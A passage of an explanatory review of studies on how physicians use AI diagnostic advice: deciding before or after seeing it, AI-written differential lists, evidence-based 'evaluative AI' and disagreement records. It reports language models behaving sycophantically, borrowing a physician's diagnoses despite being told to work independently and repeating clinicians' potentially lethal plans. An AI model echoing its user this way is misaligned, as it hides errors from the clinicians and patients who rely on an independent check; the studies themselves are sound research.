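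Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 150 people from the general public. A chatbot helped them plan a trip and prepare a work presentation while steering them toward particular choices. Participants without protection followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the results cannot show that writing a response did harm, but they give no reason to think that more effort automatically means more protection. Responding to a warning is also a different task from diagnosing a patient before seeing advice.

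### Skin photographs and 153 primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared primary care physicians' decisions when they decided before seeing the AI's answer and when they saw it first, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. The study is close to a direct test of whether deciding first helps clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, and the December 2025 preprint describes the methods and results in detail.

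Each of the 153 physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without a history or examination, and typed their three leading diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can resemble eczema). An image-recognition model gave a diagnosis for each photograph. The researchers selected the photographs so that the model would be right on about 9.5 of the 12 on average. The errors were the model's own, which makes the wrong advice more realistic than in trials where researchers write it.

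Some physicians saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers instructed GPT-4V to explain whatever diagnosis it received, right or wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of two orders. The commit-first group entered their diagnoses, saw the AI's answer and could then revise. The AI-first group saw the AI's answer with the photograph and entered their diagnoses. The software then hid the AI's answer and asked them to reconsider.

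This design gave both groups two attempts, so neither had the advantage of an extra look. But the AI-first group had to reconsider with the AI's answer hidden, which doctors do not normally have to do in practice. This may have weakened the AI's influence and reduced the difference between the groups.

The table shows the physicians' results after statistical adjustment. Positive numbers mean that the commit-first group had the higher figure.

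| Outcome | Commit-first minus AI-first (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of top diagnosis, first attempt | −22.6 | −29.7 to −15.4 |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis, second attempt | −2.0 | −9.1 to 5.0 |
| Share of deferential physicians: AI's diagnosis alone | 0.2 | −16.8 to 17.3 |
| Share of deferential physicians: with similar photographs | −9.0 | −30.5 to 12.5 |
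| Share of deferential physicians: with heat map | −9.9 | −25.1 to 5.2 |
| Share of deferential physicians: with written explanation | −12.1 | −28.6 to 4.4 |

The gap at the first attempt was large because only the AI-first group had seen any advice. By the second attempt, the groups were about equally accurate. The same comparison among 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, gave a final difference of only 0.5 points, with a narrow interval from −1.7 to 2.6.

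The order could have affected how often physicians caught the AI's mistakes even though overall accuracy was equal. The AI was wrong on only about a fifth of the photographs, so if committing first had raised physicians' accuracy on those by 20 percentage points and changed nothing else, their overall accuracy would have risen by only about 4 points. The interval for the second attempt includes that figure.

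Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both physicians and the public. However, the preprint's tables on the effect of order give each group's accuracy only for all photographs combined, not separately for those the AI got right and wrong, so readers cannot check the size of the effect or how certain it is.

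In the preprint, Xu and colleagues rely more on deference when they discuss order. They call a participant deferential if all of her correct answers came on photographs that the AI also got right. They report that, with written explanations, showing the AI first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the difference was 12.1 points, and neither this nor the other three adjusted differences was statistically significant.

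The measure could also count a physician as deferential even if she never followed the AI's advice. Before the physicians saw the AI's answer, their top diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If the AI was wrong on two photographs that were no harder than the rest for a physician who ignored it, she would still misdiagnose both about 78% of the time.

These results are the basis for Xu's statement that physicians deferred more to a recommendation they saw first. They point in the expected direction but are much weaker than that statement suggests. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* says the *Nature Medicine* findings suggest that interfaces that require an initial hypothesis "may mitigate overreliance". The preprint's evidence is too weak to support a claim stronger than "may".

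### Were the physicians really resistant to wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong AI answers had almost no effect on the accuracy of physicians who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They attribute this resilience to expertise. If they are right, this would be good news for the workflow and would contrast with the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

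The primary care physicians' stable accuracy doesn't show that they rejected the AI's mistakes, because their accuracy may have been too low to fall much. They were mostly wrong about the skin photographs before they saw any advice. A physician who changed her diagnosis from psoriasis to the AI's equally wrong eczema would have accepted a wrong recommendation without lowering her accuracy. The radiologists could usually read a mammogram correctly, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

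A comparison with 320 medical students gives the claim some support. The researchers gave them the same task, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Experience seems to make people less willing to follow an AI, but that is only useful if they are more likely to reject its wrong advice than its right advice.

The physicians in this study may not have been very selective about the AI's advice. Seeing the AI's answer raised the accuracy of their top diagnosis by about 21 points, from 11.5% to 33%, while the AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. When the AI was right, physicians put its diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time, and less often if they reached any correct answers despite wrong advice.

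This retention rate is low, but committing first does not seem to be the reason, since the AI-first group reached similar accuracy. Many physicians apparently added the AI's diagnosis to their list without ranking it first. The share who had the right diagnosis among their three rose from 16.1% to about 60%. In a clinic, having the right diagnosis on the list might be enough to prompt a biopsy or a referral, so the low accuracy of the top diagnosis probably overstates the harm.

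Deferential physicians had been about 19 points less accurate than the others before they saw the AI's answer. Part of that gap follows from the definition of deferential, because a physician who recognises more conditions unaided is more likely to get one right when the AI is wrong. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that those who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray, which is still plausible. Committing first may also protect these physicians least, because someone who doesn't know the condition can enter a diagnosis but has little basis for defending it.

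### A trial with 70 physicians

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using full written cases and a language model. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were residents. They had an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

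The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed standing instructions from the researchers. In the AI-first workflow, physicians first pasted the case into the AI, which returned five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps. The physicians then wrote their own answers. The clinician-first workflow was a commit-first workflow, in which physicians first answered using their usual resources, such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and had to either keep or revise their answers.

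The AI also produced a synthesis view, a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's. The table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, and gave brief evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI further. The clinician-first group received this view straight after the AI's recommendations, while the AI-first group could choose whether to open it. In 10% of clinician-first cases, the AI failed to display it.

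| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who had no further conversation with the AI | 11% | 33% |

Physicians in the clinician-first group scored 75% on their first answers, using only conventional resources before they consulted the AI. Both workflows scored significantly higher. The trial had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the clinician-first group's gain may have come from looking at the case again.

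The 3-point difference in final scores between the workflows could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, in favour of AI first). The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The difference in time was also not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six clinician-first participants who had not followed the instructions.

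Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) than those who committed first on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. This is the strongest result against committing first in either physician study, because these are the decisions that affect the patient. However, it was a secondary outcome, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

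Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. In the clinician-first group, the actionable score rose after the AI review in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). In 11 of those 12, it fell by one point out of four. The researchers could count these losses because the physicians had recorded an answer beforehand. The AI-first group may have had similar losses, but nobody could detect them without an earlier answer. Even if committing first doesn't change what doctors decide, it lets a hospital see when the AI has made a doctor's answer worse.

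Fourteen of the physicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's output never went beyond the required exchange with it, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading that output. Entering an opinion first did not make them refuse to revise it, but it is unclear how many of the changes were improvements.

### Why the trial does not measure detection

Everett and colleagues tested whether generally good AI advice improves physicians' answers. They planted no errors in the advice and did not sort the cases by whether the advice was right, so the trial provides neither a detection rate nor a retention rate.

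This matters because someone who copied the AI's answers without reading the case would have scored well. The paper gives the AI's score without a physician as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the main results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% appears to be the rounded median, and the 87% the average. By any of these figures, the AI alone scored much higher than the physicians did without it, and at least as high as either group did with its help.

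Showing the AI's answer first might therefore have produced better decisions because physicians deferred to it more. Deferring helps when the advice is usually better than the physician's own answer and harms when the advice is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish useful trust from automation bias if they measure only total scores.

The two groups also differed in ways other than order. The clinician-first group saw the synthesis view automatically, and the AI gave them different advice because it had already received their answers. This difference in advice, rather than the order in which physicians did their thinking, may explain part of the AI-first group's advantage.

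An earlier trial by some of the same researchers is another reason for caution about the size of the benefit. It used the same cases with an ordinary version of the chatbot and found no significant improvement in physicians' performance. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement in the new trial to the custom design. They may be right, but 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so greater familiarity could also have helped.

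### The AI can anchor on the doctor

A second opinion is useful as a check only if it is independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case on its own before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher running the sessions noticed signs that it was not doing so.

The team then examined 58 encounters from two of the six cases, 29 from each workflow. In the clinician-first workflow, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters. For comparison, the team matched the same physicians' diagnoses against the AI's lists from the AI-first workflow, where the AI had not seen a physician's answer. Those lists contained all three diagnoses only 3% of the time.

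The 3% figure (one of 29 encounters) estimates how often the AI would include all of a physician's ideas without knowing them. It included them all in 14 of 29 encounters when it had read them first, which suggests that it was borrowing. Its next steps showed a similar pattern, with complete overlap in 52% of clinician-first encounters and 24% of the others. The difference in how often the AI included all of the physician's ideas is large, even though the sample was small, the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and they used GPT-4o to judge whether two diagnoses matched.

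Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train many models partly on human ratings, and people may rate agreement higher than contradiction. The trial used GPT-4, which is now old. Newer models may more reliably follow an instruction to work independently, but a hospital would need to test that before relying on it.

The effect on the man with the torn aorta could be serious. Suppose his physician enters heart attack, unstable angina and pericarditis. If the AI lists five diagnoses and repeats her three, only two places are left for others. If aortic dissection isn't in either, the list will look like independent confirmation of her whole differential. That confirmation would be false, and she would have been better off without a second opinion.

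The trial does not show how often this happens. Overlap is harmless when the physician's diagnoses are right, and the clinician-first group's scores improved after consulting the AI. But the main argument for committing first is that a disagreement will alert the physician to a mistake, and the anchoring weakens that argument because an AI that has seen her answer is less likely to disagree with her when she is wrong.

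### Keeping the two opinions apart

The obvious remedy is to run the AI without letting it see the physician's answer. An instruction to ignore the answer was not enough in Everett and colleagues' trial, so the software has to withhold it. It could do so in four steps:

1. The software sends the patient's findings to the AI and stores its response out of sight.
2. The physician enters her own diagnosis and plan.
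3. The software shows her the stored response without changes.
4. A separate request gives the AI both answers and asks it to compare them.

With this order of steps, neither the physician nor the AI can anchor on the other's opinion, because the AI responds before she makes her entry and its response stays hidden until she commits. The synthesis view can still lean toward her opinion in the last step, since the AI has both answers by then. That is a smaller problem if the AI's original response stays on the screen beside the synthesis.

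With this arrangement, the AI can still anchor on the triage note. The physician may also have written the notes herself, putting the findings that fit her suspicion first and the blood pressures near the end. Sending the AI measurements and test results without anyone's interpretation would help, although a good history always involves some judgement about what to include. Everett and colleagues tested none of these remedies.

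A physician can get much of the benefit of deciding first with an ordinary chatbot. She can write her diagnosis on paper, give the chatbot only the findings, and compare the two answers. Asking "I think this is a heart attack, do you agree?" reveals her diagnosis and loses the independence that committing first is meant to provide.

### The case for early suggestions

There is also a serious argument for giving doctors suggestions before they have formed an opinion, while they are still with the patient and deciding what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. If a doctor doesn't think of aortic dissection, she may not measure blood pressure in both arms, and comparing her diagnosis with an AI's later can't supply the missing measurements.

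In a randomized trial, *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015), Olga Kostopoulou and her colleagues had general practitioners question and examine computer-simulated patients. Some doctors received a list of possible diagnoses before they gathered further information, others received suggestions only after they had reached a diagnosis, and a control group received none. Early suggestions improved accuracy, but late suggestions, which resemble showing clinicians an AI's answer after they have decided, did not clearly improve it.

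The trial predates today's language models and was designed to test whether suggestions help doctors, not whether doctors reject bad ones. It is still important evidence against assuming that having doctors decide first is the safe default. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may have stopped collecting the information that would reveal a mistake, and may interpret new suggestions as supporting that diagnosis.

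The difference between gathering information and interpreting it could explain much of the apparent conflict. In the experiments by Xu and Everett, physicians received all their information at the outset, so an early suggestion could affect how they interpreted it but could not lead them to ask a better question. Seeing the AI's answer early therefore risked anchoring them on it without helping them learn more about the case. In a real consultation, it could help them learn considerably more.

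The content of the suggestion probably also matters. Doctors in Kostopoulou's study received several possible diagnoses to consider, whereas the AI in the dermatology study named one disease. A list leaves the doctor to choose, but it can still mislead her if it omits the right diagnosis.

The AI's error rate affects the value of any prompt and may help reconcile the findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that committing first raises the share of AI errors physicians catch by 20 percentage points and lowers the share of correct recommendations they keep by 5. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, physicians catch two more errors and reject 4.5 more correct recommendations. If it is wrong in 40 cases out of 100, they catch eight more errors and reject three more correct recommendations. The two effects are equal when the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Committing first could therefore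 protect people who use a poor AI and slightly lower the average score of people who use a very good one. Both the experiment on meals and Everett's result are compatible with this explanation, but neither proves it.

Hospitals might reasonably want physicians to decide on a dangerous treatment before seeing the AI's answer, even if the AI is usually right, because a mistake there can do more harm.

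A combined workflow might keep the advantages of both orders. At the start of the consultation, the AI would offer a short, unranked list of dangerous conditions to check for. The physician would examine the patient and enter her own diagnosis, and only then would the software show the AI's top diagnosis, generated without access to hers. None of these trials tested that sequence. A good test would let physicians gather information, include known errors in the AI's advice, and report detection and retention separately for each order.

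## Do alternatives still help when the AI writes the list?

An AI-written list can remind a physician of a disease she hadn't thought of. Internists working through difficult published cases listed the right diagnosis more often with an AI's help than with a search engine. But radiologists who received a list repeated the AI's mistakes much more often than radiologists who received a single diagnosis. In four Swiss emergency departments, doctors had to consult software that suggested diagnoses, and their patients did not measurably benefit. Only the radiology experiment measured how clinicians handled wrong AI advice, but it did not compare lists and single diagnoses on the same errors.

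### Reading alternatives instead of thinking of them

When an alternatives prompt asks the physician treating the man with the torn aorta for other diagnoses, she has to recall "aortic dissection" herself. Recognising it on a list the AI supplies is easier. This is the main argument for supplied lists, and it fits the checklist experiment by Kämmer and colleagues, in which a printed list helped students greatly when it contained the right disease.

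To think of a second diagnosis herself, the physician usually has to go back to the patient's findings, where she might notice the two blood pressures. She can read the AI's list without looking at the notes again. If the AI has left out dissection, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing, and a list of heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism and pericarditis looks thorough.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reproduce a GPT-4 list with this flaw. The patient was a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye. She had a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver and spine. When the researchers asked for a differential diagnosis, GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour (an inflammation), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis,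 but not melanoma. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning about the same patient, it named metastatic melanoma of the eye.

GPT-4 also explained why each of the last four diagnoses was less likely than the first. A radiologist reading these explanations might feel that someone had already compared the alternatives, and so might accept the first diagnosis more readily. For the man with chest pain, the line "aortic dissection: less likely, given the ST elevation" could be more dangerous than not mentioning dissection, because it gives the physician a reason to stop considering it.

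Spitzer and colleagues call the risk an illusion of completeness. They borrow the idea from 1978 research by Baruch Fischhoff and others on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. People who see several named branches may not notice that others are missing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five diagnoses create a stronger illusion than fewer would, but they could not test this because every list in their radiology experiment had five.

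### What radiologists did with three kinds of advice

In the experiment, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients online. For each patient, they read a description of about 55 words, viewed one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis in their own words. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, so the results are direct evidence of how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. But no group had to write down alternatives, so the results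 only concern how the AI presents its answer.

| Advice | Radiologists | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Matched the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
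| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% | 91–94% |

The last two columns show ranges because the researchers counted cases separately by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, "matched" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the list's first entry.

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy over working without AI, and accuracy was 9.7 points higher with it than with the list (interval 3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses that came alone or with step-by-step reasoning, but only 20 to 37% of wrong diagnoses at the top of a list. They were also least likely to keep correct advice when it came with a list.

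GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first on seven of the 20 lists. The right diagnosis was second on three of these, so a radiologist could have corrected the error by choosing the next item. It was missing from the other four, so the radiologist would have had to think of it without the AI's help. The main results do not separate these two groups, although only the lists missing the right diagnosis can test whether a list makes radiologists less likely to think of diagnoses it omits.

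### Did the list cause the extra mistakes?

The difference in overall accuracy is weak evidence against lists, because the AI gave some groups better advice than others. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 13 cases when it wrote a list and in 16 when it reasoned step by step. This 15-point difference is larger than the 9.7-point difference in accuracy between the two groups of radiologists. Even if both groups had trusted the AI's first diagnosis equally, the group with step-by-step reasoning would have done better.

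Unequal accuracy alone cannot explain why radiologists repeated so many of the list's mistakes, because the repeat rate counts only cases where the AI was wrong. But GPT-4 made seven errors with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so it must have correctly diagnosed at least three of the patients behind the list's errors when it reasoned step by step. Those errors may have been unusually plausible. "Metastatic carcinoma" is nearly right for a woman with metastatic melanoma, and a radiologist might well have written it without help.

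Radiologists may also have reached the same answer as GPT-4 without copying it. The best check would be how often the 24 radiologists without AI gave the same wrong answers that GPT-4 listed first. If they gave "metastatic carcinoma" half the time, much of the apparent deference would be coincidence. The main results do not include that comparison.

The researchers tried twice to correct for the AI's unequal accuracy. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning still had about 2.8 times the odds of a correct answer as those given the list. However, by default the paper counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. If the adjustment followed that default, it counted the three lists with the right diagnosis in second place as correct.

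The second included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Radiologists got 95.8% right with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI.

The reported percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and radiologists with the list are unlikely to have reached 95.8% unless GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The analysis therefore shows that a list does little harm when the AI is right, but not whether it makes the AI's errors harder to catch, because the subset probably contains almost none.

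The claims for step-by-step reasoning are also too strong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The gain over showing only a diagnosis seems to come mainly from better advice and from radiologists accepting more of it when it was right. Fluent reasoning can mislead, too. HospiMedica reports that a language model's explanations were especially persuasive to the members of the public in Xu and colleagues' skin study.

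Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may work better with AI that is more accurate than GPT-4. A more accurate model would give clinicians fewer errors to miss, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. The experiment gives good reason not to count an AI-written list as a safeguard. We don't yet know whether the list makes clinicians worse at catching errors. An experiment could settle this by showing every group the same wrong diagnosis and changing only what is shown with it.

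### Longer and better lists from physicians

The best results for AI-written lists come from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). The Google researchers built AMIE, a language model for diagnostic reasoning, and gave it to 20 US internists. The cases were 302 published diagnostic puzzles from Massachusetts General Hospital, which are much harder to diagnose than ordinary patients' cases.

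Two internists worked on each case. Each first wrote three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references. The other could also use AMIE, and usually began by asking it for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

| Outcome | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the final list | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 24.3% | 25.2% |
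| Cases where the list gained the right diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Cases where the list lost it | 12 | 11 |
| Median length of final list | 7 | 8 |
| Average time to revise the list (minutes) | 7.2 | 7.3 |

AMIE added the right diagnosis to the internists' lists about twice as often as searching did and took no extra time. The internists dropped the right diagnosis about equally often with either kind of help, so there is no sign that the AI's suggestions crowded out good ideas. Both kinds of help also raised how often they ranked the right diagnosis first, from 15.9% unaided, but AMIE was hardly better than searching at this.

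For the man with chest pain, that could be enough. If dissection is fourth on the physician's list and she orders a CT scan to exclude it, ranking heart attack first does little harm. The benefit is smaller for diseases that a doctor would investigate only if she thought them likely.

AMIE's own lists included the right diagnosis 59.1% of the time, more often than the lists of internists who used it. In interviews, the internists said they filtered out suggestions they considered irrelevant, and the researchers found that the internists also anchored on their own first lists. Both could explain why some of AMIE's correct suggestions were missing from the internists' final lists.

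About 41% of AMIE's lists lacked the right diagnosis, and McDuff and colleagues did not report what happened in those cases. Their results therefore don't contradict the radiology experiment, since a list can help physicians overall and still make some of its errors hard to notice. Writing a first list unaided may also have protected the internists, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's list without having to commit to anything.

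### Compulsory suggestions for real patients

The DDX-BRO trial tested diagnoses suggested by software in working emergency departments, where doctors have to collect the facts that a printed case would give them. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,204 patients at four Swiss hospitals. Each department alternated between periods with the software and periods of usual care.

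The software, Isabel Pro, is not a language model. After taking a history and examining the patient, a resident typed in the signs and symptoms that seemed relevant and received a list of diagnoses to consider. Study nurses reminded residents to use the software, and the residents used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients in the software periods.

The researchers counted a patient as at risk of a poor-quality diagnosis if, within 14 days, the diagnosis changed or the patient needed unplanned care, died, or was moved from a ward to intensive care soon after admission. This happened to 18% of patients in each group (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The interval is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Diagnoses changed for 7% of patients in the software group and 9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

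The measure was also loose. Two emergency specialists reviewed the records of 100 patients and found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in 54% of those who met the definition and 4% of those who did not. Some of the bad outcomes the trial counted therefore did not result from a doctor overlooking a disease, and no list could have prevented them.

In a secondary result, residents recorded no diagnosis besides the main one for 79% of patients in the software group and 78% in the other group. The software was meant to broaden the differential, but residents in its group recorded alternatives no more often. They may have considered its suggestions and ruled them out before the patient left. Even so, a hospital can't assume that doctors who have to request a list will use what is on it.

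Hautz and colleagues think written cases make such software look better than it is, because people can only make reasoning mistakes on paper. In a busy department, doctors also get interrupted and fail to collect information. If the resident with the chest-pain patient doesn't type in the two blood pressures, Isabel Pro can't use them.

Usual care in the trial was also hard to improve on, because residents discussed every patient with a consultant, who may already have supplied the missing alternatives. A doctor working alone at night might gain more. The trial excluded patients with chest pain because emergency departments have well-established procedures for them. It did not record how doctors responded to wrong suggestions, so it provides no detection rate. The trial is direct evidence on whether suggested diagnoses help in real care, but its findings may not apply to language models.

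### When the AI's list repeats the physician's

An AI's list is most useful when it contains a diagnosis the physician hasn't thought of. That is less likely if the AI has read her list first. Everett and colleagues noticed this in their trial, and some of the same researchers have now measured it across newer models.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran simulations on 61 published cases with no physicians taking part. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which varied mainly in how much reasoning a model did before answering. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then again after being given a clinician's differential and proposed next steps and told to do its own analysis.

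When the clinician's list lacked the true diagnosis, the share of AI lists containing it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for the most resistant configuration, a version of Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

The models also repeated dangerous plans. The researchers had replaced the clinician's next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make, and other clinicians graded each mistake by how much harm it could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps in the most serious category, which could lead to death, while the most resistant configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. In the chest-pain case, an AI making the same error would read the physician's plan for anti-clotting drugs and include them in its own.

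A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing a resistant model, and changing the prompt's wording seems to help too. In three newer models, telling the AI that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to a misleading list. Withholding the clinician's list until the AI has written its own is still the simpler protection, but it also gives up the benefit of a good list, which raised the share of AI lists with the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from the AI repeating the clinician's own correct answer, which would have given her no new information.

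### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Some researchers think the problem is that the AI ranks the diagnoses at all. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* that most medical "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement. This is an opinion article, but other researchers have developed and tested an alternative.

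Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, describes his version, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software can suggest possibilities or filter out unlikely ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user picks a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The user can then ask about another hypothesis or compare two.

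In the chest-pain case, the physician might start by selecting "heart attack". The software would show the ST elevation as evidence for it and the difference between the two arms as evidence against. She would see the conflicting finding even if she hadn't thought of dissection. With a ranked list, the same finding might appear only in the explanation for the fifth diagnosis, if at all.

One measure of such evidence is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of a finding's probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that blood pressure differs between the arms in 30% of patients with dissection and 3% of other patients with chest pain. The ratio is 10, so the finding has a weight of +1 on a base-10 scale. Also suppose that ST elevation occurs in 10% of patients with dissection and 20% of the others. Its ratio is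 0.5 and its weight is −0.3.

If the two findings are independent, the weights add up to +0.7, so together they make the odds of dissection about five times higher. Dissection could still be unlikely, because it is rare to begin with. The physician has to decide whether a small chance of a deadly disease justifies a scan, and Miller wants to leave this kind of judgement to the user.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested software based on this calculation. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation. But they were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it could have helped.

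In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, decisions did not improve significantly, and participants made little use of the evidence, which appeared only when they asked for it. Neither paper presents its experiment as a test on clinicians, so both count as evidence from other users.

Medical work on the idea is at an earlier stage. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses in an image, but does not show whether doctors make better decisions with it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study that uses Miller's framework, warns that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Everett and colleagues' synthesis view also showed evidence for and against each diagnosis, but they did not test its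 effect separately.

If users choose what to examine, a physician who is already sure that the patient is having a heart attack has little reason to ask for the evidence against it. The software could automatically show that evidence for whichever diagnosis she enters, before she can order treatment. Users would lose some of the control that Miller wants them to have, but the software would show the two blood pressures to a physician who wasn't looking for them, if the AI had recognised their importance.

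## Does recording disagreement with the AI expose its errors?

In a disagreement record, the clinician states whether she accepts the AI's advice and, if not, why. A clinician who answers "no" has usually already caught the error, so the record may help later patients more than the current one. One American hospital network found dozens of faulty alert rules by reading the comments staff typed when dismissing computer alerts.

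Many recorded reasons are useless, and asking for a reason only when clinicians disagree with the AI may push them toward agreeing. Recording disagreement also can't expose an error when the clinician makes the same mistake as the AI. In a study of melanoma diagnosis, clinicians had independently made the same mistake in about half of the cases the AI got wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of computer alerts and antibiotic prescribing and from experiments with AI advice, but none of them measured whether recording disagreement increases the share of AI errors that are detected.

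### Four forms of the record

Suppose the physician treating the man with the torn aorta notices that his two blood pressure readings differ and doubts the AI's suggestion of a heart attack. The table shows what she might enter in four versions of the record.

| Form | What she enters | What the hospital can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree-or-disagree button | "Disagree" | How often physicians reject the advice | Her reason and her own diagnosis |
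| Coded reason from a menu | "Conflicts with examination" | Which kinds of objection are common | The finding itself, and any reason not on the menu |
| Free text | "BP differs by 30 between arms, ?dissection, CT first" | What the AI overlooked | Consistent wording that software can count |
| Referral to a second clinician | A request for a senior colleague's opinion | How a colleague judged the dispute | Cases in which nobody disagreed |

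Referral is the only form that brings in another person while the treatment can still change. The other three could help this patient only if the physician reads the advice more carefully because she knows she will have to answer for it. If she accepts the AI's diagnosis of a heart attack, she clicks "agree" in those three and has no reason to refer the case.

Free text is the most useful form for finding a repeated fault, but a single hospital may have too few cases. If about one in 980 emergency patients with acute chest pain has a dissection, a hospital that sees 9,800 such patients a year will see about ten dissections. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI misdiagnoses five of them as heart attacks and physicians object to two. Nobody is likely to notice a pattern in two comments. Twenty similar hospitals would collect 40 comments, and if many of those mentioned blood pressure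 in the arms, the developer would know to check how the AI handles it. The hospitals would also have to store the AI's inputs and outputs so that engineers could reproduce the fault.

### What irritated comments revealed

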